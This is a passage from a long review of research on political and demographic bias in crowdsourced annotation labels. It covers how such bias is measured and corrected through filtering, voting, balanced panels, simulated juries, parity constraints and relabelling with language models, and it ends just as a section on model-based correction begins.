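To combine the labels, Luo and colleagues assumed that every annotator is always somewhat biased, but to differing degrees. Their statistical model estimates the probability that a typical annotator would choose each label. A classifier trained on these probabilities did better in validation than one trained on only the most probable label. The typical annotator depends on the pool, so a pool with more Republicans would have had a slightly different one, though with a gap of two points this would hardly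 have mattered.

*Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vague wording gives politics more influence over how people judge text, with 2,000 participants in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read statements on four issues and said whether the party behind each one was in favour, against, or took no stance. Some read clear statements, such as Democrats calling for a wealth tax on the richest Americans, while others read vague versions, such as Democrats wanting the tax system to work differently. Half of the conditions also replaced the party's name with an "X". The team preregistered its hypotheses only for the Dutch experiment.

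Nearly everyone gave the expected answer on the clear statements. Across all statements, participants whose politics were far from the party's were about as accurate as those whose politics were close to it.

For the vague statements, the result depended on the definition of a correct answer. Under a strict definition, a sentence that gives no policy direction contains no stance, so a reader who infers that the Democrats want higher taxes on the rich is wrong. A lenient definition, which the researchers added after registering their plan, accepts such inferences. Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those close to it under the strict definition, while American participants far from the party were about 5 points less accurate under the lenient one. Van der Velden and colleagues call this evidence mixed. Two correctors, one using strict rules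 and the other lenient ones, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which annotators are unreliable, even if neither considered anyone's politics.

Hiding the party's name did not reduce the influence of political distance in either country. In an exploratory analysis, however, people were about 15 points more accurate on vague statements, by the strict definition, when they could not see the name. Presumably they had less chance to use what they knew about the party to fill in what the statements left out. All the participants had volunteered for online panels, so these figures may not hold for the general public.

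Webb Williams and colleagues (2025), in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, examined American images and Dutch texts. Labels differed significantly with the annotator's gender and political identity on a range of tasks. They considered three remedies: adjusting labels according to who gave them, weighting annotators to match a target population, and modelling the subgroups separately.

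These remedies can give very different results. Suppose 90% of liberal annotators and 60% of conservative ones call a post racist. Adjusting for identity requires a reference group, so the result is 90% if that group is liberals and 60% if it is conservatives. Weighting to a population with equal numbers of each gives 75%. Training a separate model for each group keeps both figures, but a platform still has to act on one of them when deciding whether to delete the post.

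### Judging slant

A corrector looking for political bias has a harder task than someone reporting what a sentence means, because slant often lies in tone and omission. For *BiasLab*, Solaiman (2025) collected judgements of bias in 300 American political news articles about events from 2016 to 2018. Two Mechanical Turk workers read excerpts from each article and rated its tone towards the Republican and Democratic parties. They also chose reasons from a list adapted from media-literacy guides, such as emotionally charged language or the omission of one side.

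Before the main task, five workers labelled each of 16 trial articles, and two experts reviewed the results, especially where the workers had strongly disagreed. The experts concluded that some workers saw too much bias, for example by treating any criticism of Donald Trump as left-leaning. Solaiman then required workers to pass a seven-question test on recognising bias, with feedback explaining the correct answers. Such a test, like a gold question, holds workers to its writer's standard. If that standard has a political blind spot, the workers' agreement with one another will not reveal it.

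The workers' labels often differed from the reputation of the outlet that published the article:

| Workers' judgement | Articles |
|---|---|
| Agreed with each other and with the outlet's reputation | 144 |
| Agreed that the article was neutral, though the outlet was partisan | 72 |
| Agreed on a slant opposite to the outlet's | 54 |
| Disagreed with each other | 30 |

An outlet's reputation is a poor guide to a single article, so the 126 articles in the middle rows are not necessarily errors. When Solaiman gave the same task to GPT-4o, an older language model, it matched the outlet's reputation on 59% of articles, compared with 48% for the workers. Both the model and the workers tended to read subtly right-leaning articles as neutral or left-leaning. This does not necessarily show a political skew, because 202 of the 300 articles came from right-leaning outlets. Mistakes about right-leaning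 articles would have been the most common kind even if annotators were equally good at recognising slant on both sides.

If one worker called an article neutral and the other saw a slant, the rule for combining labels was to record the slant. Solaiman's reason was that "neutral" often meant "unsure", and that at least one worker overused it as a safe answer. This is plausible, but a worker who had carefully concluded that an article was fair was still overruled by one who saw bias. Solaiman did not ask about the workers' politics, so nobody can check whether the rule favoured one side's perceptions.

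Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, asked annotators about their politics. Their pool had 89 left-leaning annotators, 43 right-leaning and 26 in the centre. The annotators saw pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, organisation or idea, and judged which was more likely to come from a left-leaning author or, in other cases, a right-leaning one. The researchers had estimated each author's politics from the forums they used.

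Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators differed more often than any other groups the researchers compared. Their disagreements clustered around the names of prominent partisan figures such as Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi. When a post abused a political opponent, annotators were less likely to attribute it to their own side. For example, right-leaning annotators were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that a post calling Biden a "pedophile" came from the right.

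Shen and Rosé suggest that annotators wanted to give a good impression, which would mean that the labels were motivated on both sides. But annotators may instead have honestly judged that abuse is more typical of the other side, if they mostly know the politer members of their own.

Annotators on the same political side agreed with each other about as much as annotators in the whole pool did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole pool scored 0.39, left-leaning annotators 0.43 and right-leaning annotators 0.37. NUTMEG would have had to treat much of the disagreement within each side as carelessness.

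### Whether one side is more biased

If people on one political side were generally less biased, a developer could recruit correctors from that side. Many people believe their own side is less biased. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 951 visitors to a psychology website. Democrats considered the average Republican much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans believed the reverse.

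To test these beliefs, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. Each experiment used something close to mirrored pairs. In one from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters murder. The studies described the same methods and differed only in their findings, yet both groups on average rated the research as better when it supported their view. In another, from 2003, Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy more when they believed their own party backed it.

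Ditto and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives were, on average, about equally biased. They measured bias as the correlation between a person's ratings of material and whether it suited that person's politics. The correlation averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Within experiments, the average difference between the two groups was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038).

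Individual experiments varied widely. In a 2017 experiment on gun control, the correlation was 0.35 for conservatives and 0.07 for liberals. In a 2009 experiment on the same subject, it was 0.27 for liberals and −0.25 for conservatives, who preferred the evidence against their own position. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference between the two sides in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.175 in one direction to 0.175 in the other, and they could not identify what causes the variation. A developer correcting labels about gun control therefore can't assume that the two sides are equally biased on that subject, even though they are equally biased on average.

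Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the two groups. They also argued that the measured behaviour is not irrational, and that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy. They read other research as showing that epistemic virtues are more common among American liberals.

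Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the experiments covered many of the most disputed subjects in American politics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. They agreed that most of the experimenters had not set out to compare the two sides, but considered this an advantage because those experimenters had little reason to favour either result. They thought it equally plausible that a mostly liberal profession would choose topics on which conservative bias was easier to notice, but conceded that both suspicions are conjecture.

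The dispute about rationality bears directly on label correction. Under Bayes' rule, which the Dawid–Skene method uses to combine labels, people who start with different beliefs should still differ after seeing the same evidence. Ditto et al. accept this, but they included only experiments in which participants judged the material itself, such as the quality of a study. They argue that people should judge that quality independently of their existing beliefs, because anyone who judged evidence only by its fit with those beliefs could never discover a mistake.

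That answers part of the objection, but a perfectly rational reader can still rate identical studies differently. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. The reader also thinks that half of all studies are sound, that sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones are no better than a coin toss. Sound studies should then report deterrence 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. If a study reports deterrence, the chance that it is sound is

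$$\frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.50} \approx 62\%.$$

If it reports no deterrence, the chance is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%. The reader therefore trusts the study that fits their beliefs far more than the other, even though they have followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Participants in the experiments could often read about a study's methods, so its findings gave them less additional information about its quality. The example therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But in 27 of the 51 experiments, the researchers varied the source of the material instead of its content, for example by changing which party supported a policy. Voters may learn something about how a policy would work from knowing which party supports it.

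The same calculation applies to a corrector judging an annotator, with a label in place of the study. If half of all annotators are careful and right 90% of the time, while the others guess, a corrector who is 90% sure that a post is hateful and then sees the label "not hateful" should lower their estimate of the chance that the annotator is careful from 50% to 26%. A corrector who is 90% sure that the post is not hateful should raise that estimate to 62%. Both correctors reason properly from their beliefs, and each has grounds to distrust annotators the other trusts.

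Baron and Jost are also right that these experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. Two groups can equally favour evidence that suits their views even if one group's beliefs are more accurate. But this also limits their own position, because the 51 experiments don't support the view that liberals judge more accurately.

### Researchers as judges

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, cite two experiments which suggest that training in research does not protect people from these effects. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. One version reported that the activists had higher well-being than other students, and the other reported that they had lower well-being. Left-leaning reviewers ranked the manuscript significantly higher when it favoured the activists. In the other experiment,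 Norwegian researchers rated the design of a fictitious study on relations between majority and minority groups. Those who read a version with a left-liberal conclusion rated the same design more highly. Because each reviewer was randomly assigned a version, the experiments are good evidence that the conclusion changed the rating.

Borjas and Breznau's own analysis of how researchers produce results uses an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Beforehand, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

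The raw averages differed little, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. A positive number means immigration increases support for social programmes. After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 0.031. A change of that size moves a result from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

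Five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap. For example, teams could count all the immigrants in a country or only recent arrivals, and could include every available country or only some of them. A researcher could defend either option in each case. An earlier analysis of the experiment, co-written by Breznau, had found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, but it had adjusted for the design choices. Borjas and Breznau argue that this adjustment hid the effect of politics, because politics influenced the results through those choices.

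Other participants also scored each team's design without knowing its authors or results. Moderate teams averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Strong opinions may lead to worse methods, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which are not always the most accurate.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but disputed the conclusion. The original analysis gave each mixture of academic disciplines its own baseline. When only one team had a given mixture, the baseline fit that team exactly, so the team contributed nothing to the estimated effect of politics. Auspurg and Brüderl say this coding error removed 80 results from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. Once they restored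 those teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they defined and weighted the results as the earlier paper had.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the critique, adds that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect in 88% of them, by a looser standard of significance. The counts differ so much because each pair chose which versions were reasonable. One of their main disagreements is over whether to adjust for discipline, since the effect is small without that adjustment. Borjas and Breznau consider it essential because a discipline may shape both its members' politics and their methods. Auspurg and Brüderl respond that an effect that appears only after an adjustment is often a sign of a badly specified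 model, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, where they deny that there was a coding error and maintain that nothing in the critique warrants a correction. The finding still looks weak, because only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration and the conclusion depends on how the analysis treats four teams. Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory. The data are also too sparse to show that the researchers' politics had no influence.

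Guessing at researchers' motives is as risky as guessing at annotators', because it is unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes. Those libertarians would welcome a negative estimate.

### Which side is wrong

As with groups A and B, a gap between liberal and conservative ratings does not show which side is mistaken, and neither does a correlation between ratings and politics. An annotator's error is the rating minus the correct value. The correct value of a given post is the same for everyone, so subtracting it shifts all the ratings equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. In Sap and colleagues' 15-post study, conservatism has a correlation of −0.44 with ratings of the anti-Black posts, so it has the same correlation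 with errors, whatever the correct ratings are. The two sides' errors therefore differ on average, but the correlation does not show whose are smaller. If there is no correct rating, the correlation measures only a difference in standards.

Removing the correlation between raters' politics and their labels does not necessarily remove an error. A corrector could eliminate the correlation by raising conservatives' ratings to the liberal average or by lowering liberals' ratings to the conservative average. A dataset in which politics no longer predicts the labels could match either side's view, or neither.

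Unlike these correlations, mirrored pairs can show that a person applies different standards to similar cases. One of the posts in Sap and colleagues' study reads "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Its mirror image would be about white doctors. An annotator who calls only one of the two racist, whichever it is, is treating the groups differently. But people disagree about whether the posts are alike. Some would say that the post about black doctors does more harm because of the history of discrimination behind it, while others would say that racial prejudice is equally wrong whoever its target is. The obvious mirror of the white history month post doesn't work because the United States already has a Black History Month.

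## Experiments on filtering, voting and balanced panels

Mirrored pairs are difficult to write and open to dispute, so many developers rely on filtering and voting rules, which need only the labels they already have. Researchers have tested how much honest dissent these rules remove along with the errors, and whether methods designed to be even-handed do better.

### Removing unreliable annotators

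*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods of finding spammers, annotators who click through a task for the money without doing it properly. Each method scores every annotator's reliability from the labels alone, and the developer then removes the lowest scorers.

MACE, which builds on the Dawid–Skene method, assumes that an annotator either gives an item its true label or spams. When spamming, the annotator follows a personal habit, such as always answering "no". MACE estimates these habits and the probability that each annotator gives the true label, and uses that probability as the annotator's score. CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other annotators by the annotator's agreement with the combined label, and disagreement lowers the score less on items that annotators disagree on widely. The remaining method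 averages Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, over all the pairs an annotator forms with others.

Testing these methods requires data in which the spammers have already been identified, and few research teams keep spammers' labels. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. The first, DICES-350, comes from a study of chatbot safety in which 123 annotators, including 19 known spammers, rated the same 350 items. The second comes from a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 known spammers, answered 16 questions about their experiences of working on the platform.

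On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone, which is right about 167 of the 207. Removing a spammer adds one correct decision and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff must have been genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa were more accurate than keeping everyone as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth's accuracy quickly fell below that baseline.

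Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among genuine annotators. Once a method removed more than about 5% of annotators, the filtered average moved away from the genuine one. Filtering also usually made the remaining labels more uniform, and CrowdTruth had the strongest effect. The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, which is at most 6 people in DICES-350 and 10 in the survey. As a result, a developer who follows this advice will keep most of the spammers.

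The methods do badly because real spammers are less random than the methods assume. Most of the known spammers gave labels similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers. Fleisig and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated spammers. All three methods were good at detecting spammers who answered at random. But when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa never did better than keeping everyone. MACE found all of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where the genuine answers clustered around the same value.

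An annotator who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, so they can score higher than a careful annotator with unusual opinions.

The study shows that these filters remove genuine dissenters, but it did not measure anyone's politics, so it does not show whether those dissenters leaned left or right. It also relies on earlier decisions about who was a spammer, some of which may be wrong. Those decisions were based on attention checks, other records and the labels themselves. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence such as the time spent on a task or test questions with unambiguous answers, neither of which depends on the annotator's opinions.

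### Agreement with the majority

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared political groups in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. They used 14,071 texts that 1,481 annotators had rated as positive or negative for research on age bias. For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels.

Average agreement was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, differences that were not statistically significant. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The test for race covers 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once, which would make this gap look more certain than it is.

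Agreement with the majority labels varied far more between individuals than between groups. Over 450 annotators, about a third of the pool, agreed very little with those labels. Within the racial groups, the standard deviation of agreement scores was about 0.26. If scores within each political group followed a bell curve with the same spread, a filter that dropped everyone below 0.1 would remove about 14% of liberals, 12% of conservatives and 11% of moderates. The filter would discard many dissenters but barely change the political makeup of the pool.

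This is evidence against the idea that majority voting always overrides one political side, but it is weaker evidence when the labels concern racism or immigration. Rating a text as positive or negative is less contentious, and an average over all texts can hide a large gap on a few. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a 50-point gap on contested posts became only a 10-point gap in overall agreement. The majority labels also included each annotator's own vote, which, with only about four labels per text, raised everyone's agreement and probably made the groups look more alike.

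### Relabelling to remove dialect bias

Filtering and voting use disagreement as a sign that a label is faulty. A corrector can instead directly change the labels they believe are wrong. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, did this for tweets in African American English, which annotators often mark as toxic because of the dialect. Their dataset had 32,000 tweets labelled toxic and 54,000 non-toxic.

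The first experiments left the labels alone. One trained a classifier to rely less on known signs of dialect. Others trained it on only a third of the data, such as tweets that were hard for a model to classify. These methods had little effect on the racial gap in flagging, measured on a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Training only on the hard tweets left the gap at 5.3 points.

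Zhou and colleagues then changed the labels in four steps:

1. Software estimated which tweets were in African American English, and the team selected the 8,260 of these that annotators had labelled toxic.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrote each tweet in the English that the software associated with white users, guided by four example translations.
3. A toxicity classifier judged the rewritten tweet.
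4. If the classifier found the rewritten version non-toxic, the original tweet's label changed from "toxic" to "non-toxic".

The relabeling changed 954 labels, about 12% of the tweets selected. A classifier trained on the new labels had a racial gap of 3.7 points, the smallest of any method tested. It wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. These two percentages come from test labels with the same dialect bias, so the racial gap is the better measure, though it assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

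The researchers set the standard for the correction by assuming that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label, and they used GPT-3 and the classifier to apply it. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. If that sample is typical, they would have rejected about 150 of the 954 changes. No panel of people who speak the dialect reviewed the changes, although Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting such speakers or experts in future.

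GPT-3 also changed more than dialect. In some tweets it replaced slang with plain equivalents, as a translator should. In another, it dropped a vulgar word from a complaint about people who reply slowly to messages. Someone who considers swearing toxic could accept the researchers' assumption about dialect and still object to the tweet's new label.

The relabelling rule could change "toxic" to "non-toxic" but could not find or correct tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled harmless. Zhou and colleagues also noticed some of these errors. They judged that one tweet, which told a white user to stay out of Black people's conversations, was toxic towards white people and that annotators had missed this.

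A rule that only changes labels from "toxic" to "non-toxic" is reasonable if most of the errors are false "toxic" labels, and there is good evidence that this dialect is over-flagged. The study did not measure politics, but the rule probably brings the dataset closer to liberal annotators' ratings, because conservatives rated this dialect more harshly in Sap and colleagues' study. For posts whose only unusual feature is dialect, the change probably also makes the labels more accurate, but a developer could not assume the same for posts about race itself.

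Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using their procedure in practice. GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English, and the model sometimes produced toxic language of its own.

### Asking what others would answer

In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (2024), Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm asked annotators to predict other people's labels, hoping the predictions would be less partisan than the annotators' own labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report their labelling, has no separate category for this approach to disagreement.

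In two experiments, a total of 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans in the United States judged whether short statements were arguments, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). The main analysis covers four statements from a debating website. Two took positions associated with Democrats (for a higher minimum wage and against the death penalty), and two took positions associated with Republicans (against abortion and against gun control). The researchers thought all four qualified as arguments under the definition they gave participants, and chose them because Democrats and Republicans had judged them differently in a pilot study.

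In the first experiment, 1,260 people gave their own judgements, then a range they expected to contain the average answer of about 1,000 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans. The midpoint of the range became the new label. Half of the 1,260 could earn a bonus for narrow, accurate ranges, but the bonus made no noteworthy difference.

The gap between the parties almost disappeared. For the Democratic statements, the difference in medians fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and for the Republican statements from 0.14 to 0.01. In the second experiment, with 330 people, the gaps were smaller to begin with, at 0.05 and 0.10, and both fell to 0.01.

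Agreement between the parties did not make the labels accurate, as the averages from the first experiment show:

| Statements | Democrats' own judgement | Republicans' own judgement | Democrats' prediction | Republicans' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suiting Democrats | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Suiting Republicans | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When each party has equal weight, people's own judgements average 0.67 for the Democratic statements and 0.50 for the Republican ones, while the predictions average about 0.58 and 0.50. So the correction lowered the scores of Democratic statements by about 0.1 and hardly changed those of Republican ones. Relative to the evenly split population the researchers chose as their reference, the correction removed a political difference between annotators but introduced a skew against statements that suited Democrats. The second experiment showed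 the same pattern, with drops of about 0.13 for Democratic statements and 0.02 for Republican ones.

The second experiment helps explain this, because it asked for separate predictions about each party. Participants overestimated how much Republicans would reject the Democratic statements. For the Republican statements, they exaggerated both parties' partisanship, and the two errors cancelled out. With only two statements on each side, the direction of the skew may not hold for other topics. But predictions depend on what people believe about their opponents, so the method can introduce false stereotypes into the labels.

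Predictions can be useful when a developer has few annotators. They varied much less from person to person than people's own judgements, so the average of a small sample is more stable. Jakobsen and colleagues drew random samples from their data and found that predictions came closer than own judgements to the whole group's average judgement when there were fewer than 19 annotators per item. Most projects can afford far fewer than that. If all the annotators belonged to one party, predictions remained better up to about 40 annotators. With larger samples, chance variation in people's own judgements matters less than the fixed error in the predictions.

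The developer also has to decide whose answers the annotators should predict. Jakobsen and colleagues specified equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, which leaves out independents and everyone outside the United States. Asking about all voters, or the users of one platform, could produce different labels from the same annotators. The method also requires the developer to know beforehand that party is the trait that matters.

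### Politically mixed panels

A developer can put political opponents on the same panel instead of asking people to imagine their opponents' answers. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) had 468 American workers decide which of 1,149 tweets were political. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Some accounts targeted liberals, some targeted conservatives, and others shared news.

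Workers believed they were moderating a real website that was banning political content. Some answered the question "Is this political?" while others applied Twitter's written policy. The software assigned each set of ten posts to a team of three workers, without controlling the team's political makeup. Two of the researchers had already decided which tweets were political. They agreed on 76% of their first batch, discussed the differences, and agreed on 91% of the next. They then divided the remaining tweets between them.

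In a study by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, individual workers correctly labelled 83% to 84% of tweets from accounts that targeted conservatives, but only 69% to 73% of those from accounts that targeted liberals. The researchers then compared two ways to combine a team's answers. A majority vote was no more precise than individual workers overall. The other method was a "one-yes" rule, which counts a tweet as political if any team member says it is. With that rule and Twitter's policy, accuracy was 94% for tweets aimed at conservatives and 92% for those aimed at liberals. The odds of a correct label were more than twice as high for politically mixed teams as for politically uniform ones.

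These results are encouraging but uncertain. Teams using the one-yes rule found between 35% and 41% of political tweets, compared with about 68% for individuals. This is hard to reconcile with the rule as described, because an extra worker can only add a "yes", so teams should find more political tweets than individuals do. The paper also reports a sample of 468 people, but its figures for workers hired and excluded would leave 281.

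Team size may explain some of the benefit of mixing. After exclusions, some teams had three members and others two. A third member makes a team more likely to be mixed and gives it another chance to spot a political tweet, but the analysis did not adjust for size. Mixed teams were not always the most precise. When workers answered the plain question, 100% of the tweets that all-Republican teams called political were political by the researchers' standard, compared with 96% for teams of Republicans and Democrats. Under Twitter's policy, the figures were 75% for all-Republican teams and 95% for Republican–Democrat teams.

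Balancing a panel leaves open how it should vote. Suppose again that members of group A call contested posts toxic 80% of the time and members of group B 30% of the time, and that panel members decide independently:

| Panel | Rule | Posts labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| One from A, one from B | One "toxic" vote is enough | 86% |
| One from A, one from B | Both must vote "toxic" | 24% |
| Two from A, one from B | Majority | 74% |
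| One from A, two from B | Majority | 43% |

The evenly balanced panel produces either the highest or the lowest figure, depending on the rule. The one-yes rule favours the side more willing to apply the label, and a unanimity rule favours the side less willing to. A majority vote needs an odd number of members, which gives one side an extra seat unless the developer rotates that seat or gives it to someone from neither side.

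Thebault-Spieker and colleagues excluded liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats because there were too few to analyse. Such people might have been useful on a panel meant to bridge the parties.

### Simulated juries

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made the choice of panel an explicit setting in the software. Their system starts from 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, from a pool of 17,280 who had reported their politics, race, gender and other characteristics. It then works as follows:

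1. A model learns from each annotator's past ratings and characteristics to predict how that person would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, for example with six conservatives and six liberals.
3. The software draws 100 juries at random that fit this description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. The median of those averages is the verdict.

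On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions missed an individual's actual rating by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

A version given annotators' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for only 0.09 of the 0.29 improvement, and individual histories for the rest. Using a different analysis, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly reports that some of the polarization among annotators cannot be attributed to any possible grouping of them. A jury balanced by party, race, gender or any other grouping will not represent all the disagreement in an annotator pool.

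Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to fill the twelve seats of a jury by race, gender and political affiliation, and analysed 16 of their juries. Compared with the original annotators, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier, and annotators disagreed more than usual about the comments affected.

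It is unclear how much of that 13.6% came from the choice of jurors. The jury system was compared with a different kind of model, and it also predicted average ratings more accurately when it used the original annotators. Comparing the moderators' juries with simulated juries that matched the original pool would have isolated the effect of composition. The paper also doesn't report whether more classifications changed to toxic or to non-toxic, or which political side the affected comments favoured.

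The moderators' explanations show how a preference for certain verdicts can affect the choice of jurors. Thirteen of the 16 aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. Six expected their jury to label more comments as toxic, and three considered how likely a group was to find the content toxic. A conservative developer could use the same reasoning to choose jurors who rarely object to jokes about minorities, or who often object to jokes about Christians.

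The system can also change the jury to suit the comment. In one example, a comment with the hashtag #metoo gets six women, and one with #blm gets six Black jurors. The rationale is that people who are often targets of abuse may recognise it better. But someone has to decide which group a comment concerns. A post that criticises both the police and a protest movement could call for police officers, protesters or local residents. If the rule never reserves seats for targets of left-wing hostility, it will favour one political side, however carefully the software fills the other seats.

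Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and they recommend publishing the composition of any jury in use. Their software can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one liberal with one conservative reverses the verdict, the label depends heavily on how the developer chose the jury.

### Equal rates for different groups

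The methods so far adjust whose judgements count. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, instead constrain the finished labels. Demographic parity requires that two classes of item receive a positive label, such as "toxic", at nearly the same rate. With $A$ marking the class and $\hat Y$ the combined label, the requirement is

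$$\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)\right|\le \varepsilon,$$

where the developer chooses the permitted gap $\varepsilon$. In their experiments $A$ describes the person or comment being judged, such as whether a defendant is Black, and never the annotator's politics.

Singer and colleagues prove that a majority vote in a small crowd can magnify a bias that its members share. For example, suppose each annotator independently marks posts about one group as toxic 60% of the time and equally harsh posts about another group 50% of the time. A majority vote of five annotators marks the first set as toxic 68% of the time and the second 50%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 18. With fifteen annotators, the gap is about 29 points. But if enough annotators are reliably accurate, enlarging the crowd brings the gap closer to the one in the true labels.

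Their algorithm, FairCrowd, works on the output of any method that estimates the probability that each item is positive, including Dawid–Skene. Normally an item counts as positive if this probability exceeds 50%. FairCrowd raises the threshold for one class and lowers it for the other, by the smallest amount that brings the gap within $\varepsilon$. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the two classes' shares of the data, the thresholds are

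$$t_1=\tfrac12+\frac{\beta}{2\pi_1},\qquad t_0=\tfrac12-\frac{\beta}{2\pi_0},$$

and the software searches for the right $\beta$. With equal classes and $\beta=0.1$, an item in one class needs a probability above 60% to count as positive, while 40% is enough in the other. The software decides items exactly on a threshold partly by chance.

Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on simulated data and three real datasets: predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, comments rated for toxicity, and posts rated for hate speech. FairCrowd generally kept the gap within the chosen limit. It was usually more accurate than an earlier method that flips labels until the rates match, especially when the limit was tight. Tighter limits generally reduced accuracy, though majority voting on the reoffending data lost almost no accuracy.

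A developer worried about political skew could let $A$ record which party a post attacks. Equal rates would then mean that attacks on each party were labelled toxic equally often. But Singer and colleagues also prove that even a perfectly consistent annotator will produce unequal rates if the posts differ in content. Suppose attacks on the two parties are equally common, and that 40% of those on one party and 30% of those on the other are truly toxic. To bring the gap within 2 points, the annotator would have to mislabel at least 4% of all the posts. If annotators disagree about what counts as toxic, the true rates are in dispute, and choosing the permitted gap becomes a political decision.

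Equal rates can also hide one-sided errors. If annotators label 35% of the attacks on each party as toxic, the data satisfy parity and FairCrowd would not change the labels, even if every flagged attack on one party is abusive and half of the flagged attacks on the other are ordinary criticism.

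## Tests of language models used to correct labels

A developer who finds balanced panels too expensive can use a language model to relabel the data instead, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-3. In the study of German TikTok comments by Hakimi and colleagues, human labels cost about 8 cents each and GPT-5.2 labels about a tenth of a cent. At that price, a developer can have one model review every label in a dataset, so any political skew in the model's judgements can affect the whole dataset.

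### How a model replaces a label

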